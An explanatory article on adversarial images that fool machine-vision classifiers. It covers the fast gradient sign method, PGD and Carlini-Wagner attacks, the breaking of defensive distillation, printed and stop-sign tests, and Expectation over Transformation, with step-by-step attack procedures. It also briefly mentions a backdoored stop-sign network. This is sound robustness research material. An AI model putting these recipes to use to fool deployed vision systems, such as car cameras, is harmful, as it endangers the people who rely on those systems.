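# Adversarial images that fool machine-vision classifiers: the turtle labelled a rifle and how such inputs are made

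## What an adversarial image is

An adversarial image is a picture, sticker or object designed to make a machine-vision model label it wrongly while people still see what it shows. The best-known example is a 3D-printed toy turtle that is plainly a turtle to people, but that Google's Inception-v3 network labelled a rifle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) computed the turtle's surface colouring to produce that label.

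### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a function that takes in numbers and returns one probability for each label on a fixed list. The input numbers represent the picture, with three per pixel for red, green and blue. Inception-v3, which Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues presented in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), takes a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. The network passes these numbers through 42 layers of multiplication and addition, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The multipliers are the network's weights, and Inception-v3 has fewer than 25 million of them.

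The last layer outputs 1,000 raw scores, one per label. A score can be any number, including a negative one, so a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. With only three labels, turtle, rifle and bagel, and scores of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the classifier's answer is "turtle". If the rifle score rises to 5 and the other two stay the same, the probability of rifle becomes about 72%.

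The 1,000 labels come from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million pictures that crowd workers sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that grew out of it. "An ImageNet classifier" usually means one trained on the contest's smaller set of roughly 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, which include five kinds of turtle and many breeds of dog.

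Error rates in the contest fell quickly. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the model's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winners' error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 for a network called AlexNet, and 3.57% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained person. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced the Inception family, which entered the contest that year. Inception-v3 still gets 21.2% of pictures wrong when it is allowed only one guess for each.

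### Turning the gradient on the picture

Training sets the network's 25 million weights. It runs a labelled picture through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the probability the network gives the correct label shrinks (usually minus the logarithm of that probability). The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes slightly. Training nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more pictures.

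The computation begins with the rate at which the loss changes with each label's score, which Szegedy and colleagues write as p − q. Here p is the probability the network gave the label, and q is 1 for the label the trainer wants and 0 for all others. If the trainer wants "rifle" for the three scores above, the rates are 0.84 for turtle, −0.89 for rifle and 0.04 for bagel. Lowering the turtle score therefore helps almost as much as raising the rifle score, while changing the bagel score has little effect. The chain rule of calculus then carries these rates back through the layers to the weights.

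The training procedure that calculates how changing each weight affects the classifier's error can do the same for each of the 268,203 input numbers, because the pixel values enter the same multiplications as the weights. Using only standard training tools, an attacker keeps the weights fixed, replaces the true label with the one she wants, and changes the pixels. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes starting from a picture of an airplane, finding the direction in which small changes raise the probability of "cat", and changing the picture slightly in that direction so that the classifier labels it a cat.

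### What the attacker wants and what she can reach

A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label, as with the rifle. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, which can be very easy to achieve on ImageNet, where getting a Japanese spaniel labelled a Blenheim spaniel is enough. Success rates for the two are therefore not comparable. In computer security, "targeted" already meant attacks on particular users or samples, so *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses "error-specific" and "error-generic" instead.

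In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, she can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may be a full set of probabilities or just a label. A label alone is much less helpful, because a tiny change to the picture usually leaves it the same and so doesn't show her which changes would bring the picture closer to being misclassified. Attackers can get round this in several ways, such as building their own model to practise on. Biggio and Roli object that no attack is entirely black-box, because the attacker always knows something about the system. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and if it sorts animals, she knows that it learned from pictures of animals. They also argue that white-box tests are useful even where no real attacker would have such access, because they show how much damage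 an attack could do in the worst case.

In a digital attack, the attacker feeds the altered pixel values directly to the model. A physical attack uses something a camera can photograph, such as a printout or a sticker, so the alteration has to work despite camera noise and changes in angle, distance and light. This is much harder, so digital results are weak evidence about physical attacks.

The model under attack may also be an object detector, which finds several objects in a scene and draws a labelled box around each. Unlike a classifier, which always returns some label from its list, a detector can return nothing, so an attacker may simply want it to miss the object.

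### How large is the change?

The perturbation is the difference between the original picture and the altered one. Two distances are common measures of its size. For example, a grey picture of three pixels might have brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and be altered to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.80. The changes are +0.03, −0.04 and 0. The ℓ∞ distance is the size of the largest change to any pixel, which is 0.04. The Euclidean distance (ℓ2) is the square root of 0.03² + 0.04² + 0², which is 0.05.

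The attacker works within a perturbation budget, usually written epsilon, which is the largest distance she allows herself. If distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel, a budget of 0.04 lets her change all three pixels by 0.04. A Euclidean budget of 0.05 would rule that out, since the Euclidean distance is 0.069, but it would let her change one pixel by 0.05.

On full-sized pictures, the two measures can give very different results. Changing every one of Inception-v3's inputs by 0.01, which is two or three steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, gives a Euclidean distance of about 5.2, while changing a single input from 0 to 1 gives a Euclidean distance of only 1. An epsilon is therefore almost meaningless unless the distance measure is named.

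### Two discoveries in 2013

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than attacks on image networks. Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. For some years people hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that the most aggressive evasion they could think of got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear model, and they suspected that its nonlinearity protected it.

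*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013), which both men co-wrote, showed otherwise. Its classifiers had two classes, and a score above zero meant "malicious". The attack changes the sample in small steps, following the gradient of the score downhill. If a step takes the sample too far from the original, the attack moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. In a test on handwritten digits, a linear classifier trained on 100 images labelled an altered "3" as a "7", though the altered digit looked only faintly like a 7.

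The serious test was on PDF malware. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so the attack could only add keywords. A linear model almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the model and used a copy trained on just 100 samples. Neural networks took longer to fool because their score is almost flat in places, which left the attack with almost no slope to follow. Adding a term that pulled the sample towards legitimate files allowed the attack to continue.

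Biggio's group wanted to break security filters, whereas Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would move a picture to another label. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected this change to be meaningful, such as a different background or a reshaped object. In symbols, given a picture x and a wanted label l, they sought the perturbation r with the smallest Euclidean length such that the classifier labels x + r as l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised the size of r times a constant, plus the loss for label l, and searched for a value of the constant at which the label changed.

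The altered photographs looked like the originals, but AlexNet labelled every picture in one varied set "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If that is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, the measure Szegedy and colleagues define for their digit experiments, it is less than two steps on the 256-step scale. They stress that they picked the examples they show at random, and they report finding such a perturbation for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They named the altered images "adversarial examples".

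Adversarial images were a surprise because a network that can classify photographs it has never seen might be expected to handle a slightly altered version of a familiar one. Networks can handle random changes, but the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Digits under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them still got the correct label 51% of the time, while adversarial versions with a distortion of about 0.06, roughly one-sixteenth as large, never did.

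Surprisingly, the images also fooled networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves with no image in common, trained small networks on each half, and made adversarial images for one of them. With the perturbations at their original size, these images caused errors 26.2% of the time on a differently shaped network trained on the same half. On a network trained on the other half, the rate was 5.9%, not much above the 2.4% that random noise of similar size produced. When the perturbations were magnified to a distortion of 0.1, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, with random noise still below 3%. The effect was therefore real, but it was weak across training sets without magnification, and the test used digit networks much smaller than AlexNet. Still, the 43% error rate is hard to attribute to the accidents of one training run, so something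 about the task or the training method must have been common to both networks.

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that an adversarial image must be as close to the original as possible, and for security they are surely right. Many people got the idea from the images that were labelled "ostrich" after near-invisible changes. A minimal change is a good way to measure how sensitive a network is, but an attacker who can make larger changes will make them as large as she can to get a confident wrong answer. She can change a lot if nobody is going to inspect the picture closely.

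### What falls outside the term

Inception-v3 mislabels about one in five ordinary photographs even when nobody is trying to fool it. These errors are the baseline for measuring adversarial attacks. Unless experimenters start from pictures the model labels correctly, or report its accuracy on the unaltered ones, some of the errors they count as successful attacks would have happened anyway.

A related kind of image shows no recognisable object but still gets a confident label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved such images with a program that made random changes and kept any that raised AlexNet's probability for some label. When the program altered each pixel separately, the results looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds their median confidence was 21.59%, but for 45 of the 1,000 labels the static scored 99% or more. When the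 program instead evolved small formulas that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% in 5,000 rounds, and many images passed 99.99%. Starting from a nearly blank picture and following the gradient toward higher confidence also worked.

Many of the images that Nguyen and colleagues produced showed fragments of the object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", rather than the recognisable pictures they had hoped for. They argue that a classifier needs only the features that set one label apart from the rest. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images bred on GoogLeNet, the 2014 Inception network. Retraining with a 1,001st class for "fooling images" cut the median confidence for newly bred ones to 11.7%, but fifteen rounds of the same treatment did not help on a digit classifier.

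Whether images of static count as adversarial depends on the definition. OpenAI's definition includes them because it requires only that an attacker design the input to cause a mistake. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also requires the input to resemble a valid one to a human, which excludes them. The narrower definition fits better here because static has no true label for the model to miss.

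Making an adversarial image is different from poisoning, which means tampering with a network's training data. Biggio and Roli reproduce a case in which someone planted a backdoor in a network so that it classified a stop sign carrying a certain mark as a speed-limit sign. A passer-by could not tell that sign from one with an adversarial sticker. But the backdoor works because the attacker trained the network to associate the mark with speed-limit signs, and retraining from scratch on clean pictures would remove it. The maker of an adversarial image leaves the network's weights unchanged and searches for an input that the network already gets wrong.

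## The panda labelled a gibbon: small changes to every pixel

The simplest search for such an input takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated it on a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet labelled correctly. They added a faint pattern to the whole photograph, and GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon, although the two pictures look the same to people. Patterson, in the university lecture slides *Adversarial Examples*, rounds GoogLeNet's confidence to 58% for "panda" before the change and 99% for "gibbon" after it.

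The pattern raises or lowers each input number by 0.007. On the scale GoogLeNet uses internally, that is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Cameras and files already discard differences smaller than one step, so such differences should not change a classifier's answer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes the panda's perturbation as too small even to save in a standard 8-bit PNG file. If so, the attack works only for someone who can feed numbers straight into the network.

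### How tiny changes add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that the networks are too linear. Their argument begins with a purely linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker adds a perturbation η to the picture, the score changes by

w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

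where n is the number of inputs. Her budget limits each η to between −ε and +ε. Since the terms don't affect one another, she gets the largest total by making every term as large as it can be. She adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, or in symbols, η = ε · sign(w). (The paper leaves out the ε at this point, though its result includes it.) Each term then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the whole score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight.

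GoogLeNet takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, or 150,528 inputs. Suppose a linear classifier with that many inputs had weights of 0.001, some positive and some negative. With ε at 0.007, changing one input raises the score by only 0.000007, but changing all of them raises it by 0.007 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 1.05. In a softmax, raising one label's score by 1.05 multiplies its odds by about 2.9, which would take its probability from 25% to 49%.

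If the signs were random, about half the contributions would be positive and half negative, and they would mostly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score would move by about 0.007 × 0.001 × √150,528, or 0.003. By choosing the signs, the attacker therefore moves the score nearly 400 times as far as random noise of the same size would.

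In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, the same weights and the same limit on the change to each pixel let the aligned changes move the score by only about 0.02, which raises the label's odds by 2%. The larger picture has 49 times as many inputs, so the total effect is 49 times as large. A model with more inputs would normally have smaller weights, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If weights shrank with the square root of the number of inputs, the effect on the larger picture would still be seven times as large, while the effect of random noise would not grow at all.

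### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network doesn't compute a weighted sum of its inputs, but for small changes it behaves much like one. A small perturbation changes the loss by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change to that input. This is the same sum as before, with the gradient in place of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the best perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues named the result the fast gradient sign method:

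x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its true label, J the loss and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The sign function turns every positive entry into +1 and every negative entry into −1. If the gradient entries for three pixels are 0.9, −0.2 and 0.01 and ε is 0.04, the changes are +0.04, −0.04 and +0.04. The third pixel hardly affects the loss, but changing it doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others, because ε limits only the largest change. She also has to clip any pixel value that falls outside the valid range, as Wiyatno and colleagues point out.

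This form of the attack is untargeted, since it only makes the true label less likely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a targeted version with a minus sign, x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)), which lowers the loss for the target label t. Either version needs only one backward pass through the network, so the method is useful for making adversarial images in bulk, for example to train a network on them.

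Designers deliberately build deep networks out of nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A common one, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the linear approximation to hold for changes large enough to matter, so that a perturbation designed for a linear model would also fool deep networks.

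They tested this on handwritten digits with an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. The change is visible, but the digits are still easy to read because each pixel is close to either ink or no ink. The method is exact for a linear classifier, and the error rate of one that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep "maxout" network, which is also built from linear pieces, mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, a similar network mislabelled 87.15% of the pictures altered with an ε of 0.1.

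Training on noise didn't help. A maxout network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits. This fits the arithmetic, because random noise almost never lines up with the gradient, so the network gets very little training on changes that do.

When Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε for one digit, the raw scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of values. They also tried an RBF network, a strongly nonlinear model that gives a high score only to pictures close to a learned template. It still mislabelled 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%. But such networks generalise poorly to ordinary pictures.

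The linear argument could also explain transfer. If every network resembles the linear classifier learned from the same task, the networks should make similar mistakes. When an adversarial digit fooled both the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier, the two chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. This is decent evidence for a shared linear component, though Goodfellow and colleagues concede that such a component doesn't account for all the mistakes, and other researchers have proposed rival explanations.

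The approximation breaks down for larger steps, evidently because the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to what happens further away. In a truly linear model, a larger ε would always do more damage. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested the fast method against Inception-v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, measuring ε on the 256-step brightness scale. An ε of 2 already halved the accuracy. Increasing it to 32 made little difference, and the accuracy approached zero only at 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) likewise gives error rates of 63–69% for ε between 2 and 32.

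### Many steps instead of one

One remedy is to take several small steps and recompute the gradient before each one, which Kurakin and colleagues call the basic iterative method. Each step changes every value by 1 on the 256-level scale, in the direction of the gradient's sign. The attack then clips the picture so that no value is more than ε from the original. If a value starts at 100 and ε is 8, it stays between 92 and 108. The researchers used 10 steps for an ε of 8 and 20 steps for an ε of 16, enough for a value to reach the limit.

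An untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one dog breed for another, so a targeted version pushes the picture toward the label to which the network originally gave the lowest probability. Each step changes the pixels against the gradient of the loss for that label. This can get a dog labelled an airplane, and it made Inception-v3 mislabel most pictures even with a fairly small ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is almost the same procedure with a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the main tool for testing defences. To run it, the attacker takes these steps:

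1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to each input of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Change each input by a small fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Move any input that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Step 4, the projection, is the same as clipping when the budget limits the largest change to any input. With a Euclidean budget, the attacker instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. The method is called descent even though it raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of ready-made attacks, draws the starting noise evenly from the permitted range and supports both kinds of budget.

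The random start lets the attacker run the search many times and keep the best result. It also let Mądry and colleagues test whether PGD misses adversarial images with much higher loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of test pictures. The searches found very different perturbations, roughly at right angles to one another, but the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD. The experiment can't rule out a rare image with much higher loss that gradients don't lead to, and it covered only handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small pictures.

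Extra steps and restarts matter most against networks that are hard to fool. Mądry's group trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and it classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly. With an ε of 8 on the 256-level scale, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing it only with the one-step method would therefore have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. On a digit network trained in a similar way, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

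*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences and a common way to make adversarial images for training.

### Carlini and Wagner's formula

PGD takes a fixed budget and does as much damage as it can within it. To find out how small a change would be enough, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the size of the change into the quantity to be minimised:

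D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

Here δ is the perturbation, D measures its size, and f measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to D.

Szegedy's group had used a similar formula in 2013, with the ordinary loss in place of f. Carlini and Wagner tried seven choices of f and settled on one that uses the raw scores before softmax. It subtracts the wanted label's score from the highest score among the other labels. If turtle scores 4, rifle 2 and bagel 1, and the attacker wants "rifle", f is 4 − 2 = 2. Once the rifle score reaches the turtle score, f stays at zero and the attack only shrinks the change. An extra setting, κ, makes the attack continue until the wanted label leads by a chosen margin. This produces a more confident mistake, which is useful if the image has to fool a second model.

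The choice of f made a surprising difference. Three of the candidates, all based on softmax probabilities, reached a randomly chosen wrong label for only about half of the handwritten digits, while the version based on raw scores always succeeded. The probability of the wanted label hardly changes near the original picture and then rises steeply, so no single value of c works well for the whole search. The raw score changes almost linearly between the original and the adversarial image, which Carlini and Wagner confirmed on 1,000 test pictures from each of two datasets. This result also supports the linear argument.

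Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest c that still produced the wanted label. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the picture, and if c is too large, it makes bigger changes than it needs. They ran 20 rounds of binary search, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and adjusted w instead. Finally, they rounded every pixel value to one of the 256 levels that an image file can hold. Where the rounding spoiled the attack, they repaired it by changing one value at a time.

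They compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, and counted an attack as successful if it produced the wanted label, however large the change. For randomly chosen labels, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 2% of pictures, the iterated version on 99% and their own attack on 100%. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.01 (about two and a half brightness steps) for the iterated version and 0.006 (about one and a half) for theirs. When any wrong label would do, all three methods always succeeded, with changes of about one step. The fast gradient sign method is thus a reasonable untargeted attack on an undefended network, but it is almost useless for reaching a chosen label on ImageNet.

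In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner changed Inception-v3's classification by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel. The result was a valid image file, which the panda was not, according to the 2018 paper. Their attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, though never more than a few minutes per image. That is too slow for making millions of training images, but practical for measuring how small a change will fool a network or for checking a defence that seems to stop all other attacks.

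### How defensive distillation failed

Defensive distillation, one such defence, divides the network's raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax step. The defender first trains one network at a high temperature, typically 100, and records the probabilities it gives for every training picture. She then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. When she puts the second network into use, she sets the temperature back to 1.

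Early results for defensive distillation looked excellent. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of an existing attack from about 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that defensive distillation had blocked attacks mainly by breaking their arithmetic. A network that learns at temperature 100 compensates by producing raw scores about 100 times as large, so scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 400, 200 and 100. When the network is then run at temperature 1, softmax gives the second label a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient usually rounds to zero as well,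 and an attack that relies on it can't tell how to change the image. Carlini and Wagner modified a standard attack to shrink the scores again before softmax, made two other small changes to it, and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of handwritten digits.

Their new formula avoids the problem because it never uses the softmax output. It succeeded on every distilled network and every picture they tried, though distillation made the necessary changes somewhat larger. On CIFAR-10 the average Euclidean distance for a random target rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but spread evenly over 3,072 inputs that is still less than three brightness steps each. Dividing the scores by the temperature made other attacks work again, but not the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

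A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the tester knows why the attack failed. PGD can fail for the same reason as the attacks that distillation stopped if the tester computes its gradients from a loss function that has become flat.

### On paper and through a camera

Every attack described so far feeds exact pixel values to the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the altered pictures would still fool Inception-v3 after being printed and photographed. They printed pairs of clean and adversarial pictures on an ordinary office printer and photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let software find the pictures, straighten them and crop them to their original shape. The researchers did not try to make the perturbations more likely to survive this process.

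They measured the losses with a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial pictures that Inception-v3 labelled correctly after they were printed and photographed. A picture counted as successful if Inception-v3 had labelled the clean digital version correctly and the adversarial digital version wrongly. If 50 pictures fooled the model in digital form and 20 of them no longer did after printing and photographing, the destruction rate is 40%.

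The table shows results for 102 randomly chosen pictures per method, with an ε of 16 on the 256-step scale. Accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model's top-ranked label was correct.

| Method | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on photos of adversarial prints | Accuracy on photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
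| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Printing reversed the ranking of the methods. The least-likely-label attack fooled the classifier on almost every digital file but was the weakest attack after printing, while the one-step "fast" method lost very little of its effectiveness. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterated attacks depend on delicate combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. The size of the perturbation also mattered. With an ε of 2, even the fast method had a destruction rate of 61.1%.

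The column for clean prints matters because printing and photographing a picture makes it harder to classify, even if nobody has tampered with it. With the fast method, Inception-v3 misclassified nearly 64% of the adversarial photos, but also about 20% of the clean ones. The attack still accounts for most of the errors, though with the least-likely-label method the gap between the two error rates was only 11 percentage points.

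Kurakin and colleagues also tested an attacker who chooses which images to use. They kept only images where the clean file got the right label and the adversarial file got a wrong one with at least 80% confidence. With this selection, the destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the fast method but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method, so the iterative method's high-confidence images were less likely to survive printing. Simulations suggest that blur, noise and JPEG compression are the likely causes. They could undo 80–90% of the iterated attacks, while changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the fast and basic iterative ones.

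The viewing conditions in the experiment favoured the attacker. The photographers did not carefully control the light or the distance, but they used normal indoor lighting and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, and the software corrected any remaining tilt before the classifier received the picture. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) later used the same destruction rate to test different camera distances, and found that changing the distance severely disrupted most attacks.

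## The turtle labelled a rifle: one object, many viewpoints

In July 2017, Jiajun Lu and three colleagues at the University of Illinois suggested in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that adversarial images might not matter much in practice. Kurakin's printed pictures had fooled a classifier from roughly one camera position, but a car's camera records a stop sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. The researchers tested the effect of varying the camera's position.

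They photographed 180 stop signs from a car and tried to fool YOLO, an openly available object detector. They cropped 100 of the photographs to the sign and altered each one with three standard attacks, aiming to make YOLO detect nothing. The perturbations were large, with an ε of 51 on the 256-step scale for the fast gradient sign method, about three times the ε in Kurakin's printing test. The researchers then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres away. Because the prints are much smaller than real signs, this is like photographing a real sign from a few metres away.

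At 0.5 metres, 32% of the images made with the iterated method had lost their effect, and at 1.5 metres 86% had. For the method that Szegedy's group used in 2013, the figure rose from 51% to 93%. The fast method was weak even close up, and its figure rose from 78% to 82%. These destruction rates leave out any sign that YOLO missed even without an alteration. At 1.5 metres YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered prints, so the rates for that distance seem to rest on about 28 signs.

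Greater distance didn't always weaken the attack. Lu and colleagues also made perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier, and these came out coarser. Those made with the fast method fooled YOLO more often from 1.5 metres (a destruction rate of 22%) than from 0.5 metres (70%), though the 1.5-metre figure is based on very few signs. A camera can still pick up a coarse pattern at a distance where a fine one blurs away, so each perturbation seems to work best at a particular distance.

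The researchers also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The YOLO detector rarely got an altered sign wrong. In one case it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and detected it correctly in all the others. A majority vote over recent frames would have corrected the mistake.

Lu and his colleagues left open whether anyone could make an image that is adversarial under most viewing conditions. If nobody could, they thought adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact". Their experiment couldn't settle this, because all three attacks optimised the picture for a single fixed view and did not favour patterns that would survive a change of distance.

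### A cat that survives zooming

OpenAI published a reply, *Robust adversarial inputs*, on 17 July. In it, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. He had altered a photograph of a cat so that Inception-v3 labelled it "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by a factor of only 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". That enlargement moves the outer edges of a 299-pixel-wide picture by about a third of a pixel.

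Athalye then optimised the picture for many randomly rescaled copies at once instead of a single view, and the resulting cat picture kept its wrong label at every scale he wanted. This worked even when he changed only the cat's pixels. Another version also withstood random rotations, shifts, noise and changes in overall brightness, which he generated anew for the test.

The first version of the paper, which Athalye wrote with Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, compared three kinds of search over zooms from 1x to 5x: PGD on a single view, a search over five fixed scales, and a search that drew new scales at random for every step. If a zoom of 1.002 can undo an attack, an image made with five fixed scales may well work at 2x and 3x but fail somewhere in between. Drawing new scales for every step means that no scale in the range is permanently excluded from the search.

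The post presents the cat as a challenge to the claim that self-driving cars would be hard to trick. That goes further than the experiment, because Athalye zoomed and rotated a digital file in software and gave it to a classifier, whereas Lu's group had photographed printed signs and used a detector. But the experiment did show that ordinary attacks fail under zooming because they weren't designed to withstand it.

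### Expectation over Transformation

The new search is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). For an altered picture x′ and a wanted label y, an ordinary targeted attack maximises log P(y | x′), the logarithm of that label's probability. EOT maximises an average instead:

E[log P(y | t(x′))], with t drawn at random from T

Here t is a transformation, such as a 12-degree rotation with slight darkening, and t(x′) is the transformed picture that the classifier receives. T is the distribution of transformations the attacker expects, and E is the average over T.

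The logarithm gives most weight to the views where the attack is still failing. With only two views, raising the probability of the wanted label from 1% to 2% in one of them increases the average logarithm by about 0.35. Raising it from 90% to 91% adds only about 0.006. An image that works perfectly from the front and never from the side therefore gets a poor score.

The attacker can't compute the average over every possible transformation, so she estimates it from samples:

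1. Choose the range of each transformation, such as rotations of up to 45 degrees either way.
2. Draw a few random transformations and apply each one to the current picture.
3. Run every transformed copy through the classifier and compute the gradient of the log-probability of the wanted label.
4. Carry each gradient back through its transformation to the pixels of the untransformed picture.
5. Average the gradients and change the picture a little in the direction of that average.
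6. Bring the picture back within the perturbation budget, then return to step 2 with new random transformations.

Step 4 works for any transformation whose output changes smoothly with its input. Rotating a picture, for example, makes each new pixel a weighted sum of a few old ones, so the chain rule passes the gradient back to those old pixels using the same weights. Step 5 is valid because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

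The averaging also explains why the result still works from new views. Suppose the gradient entries for one pixel in four views are +0.4, −0.5, +0.3 and −0.2. They add up to zero, so the pixel doesn't change, even though changing it would help a lot in some views. A second pixel, with entries of +0.1, +0.1, +0.2 and +0.1, does change. Over hundreds of steps, the picture accumulates changes that help in most views.

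Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* works through a small example with runnable code. It starts with ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) on a cat photograph, changing each pixel value by at most 2 levels on a 256-level scale, with "guacamole" as the target label. After 100 gradient steps the loss is 0.0089, a probability of about 99% for that label. Rotating the picture by 22.5 degrees undoes the attack.

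For the EOT version, Athalye draws 10 random rotations for each gradient step, up to 45 degrees either way. After 300 steps, the average loss over the sampled rotations is 0.0023, and the classifier still labels the cat guacamole across the range. This takes 3,000 gradient computations instead of 100. He also raised the perturbation budget from 2 to 8, so comparing the two cats doesn't separate the effect of EOT from that of the larger perturbation.

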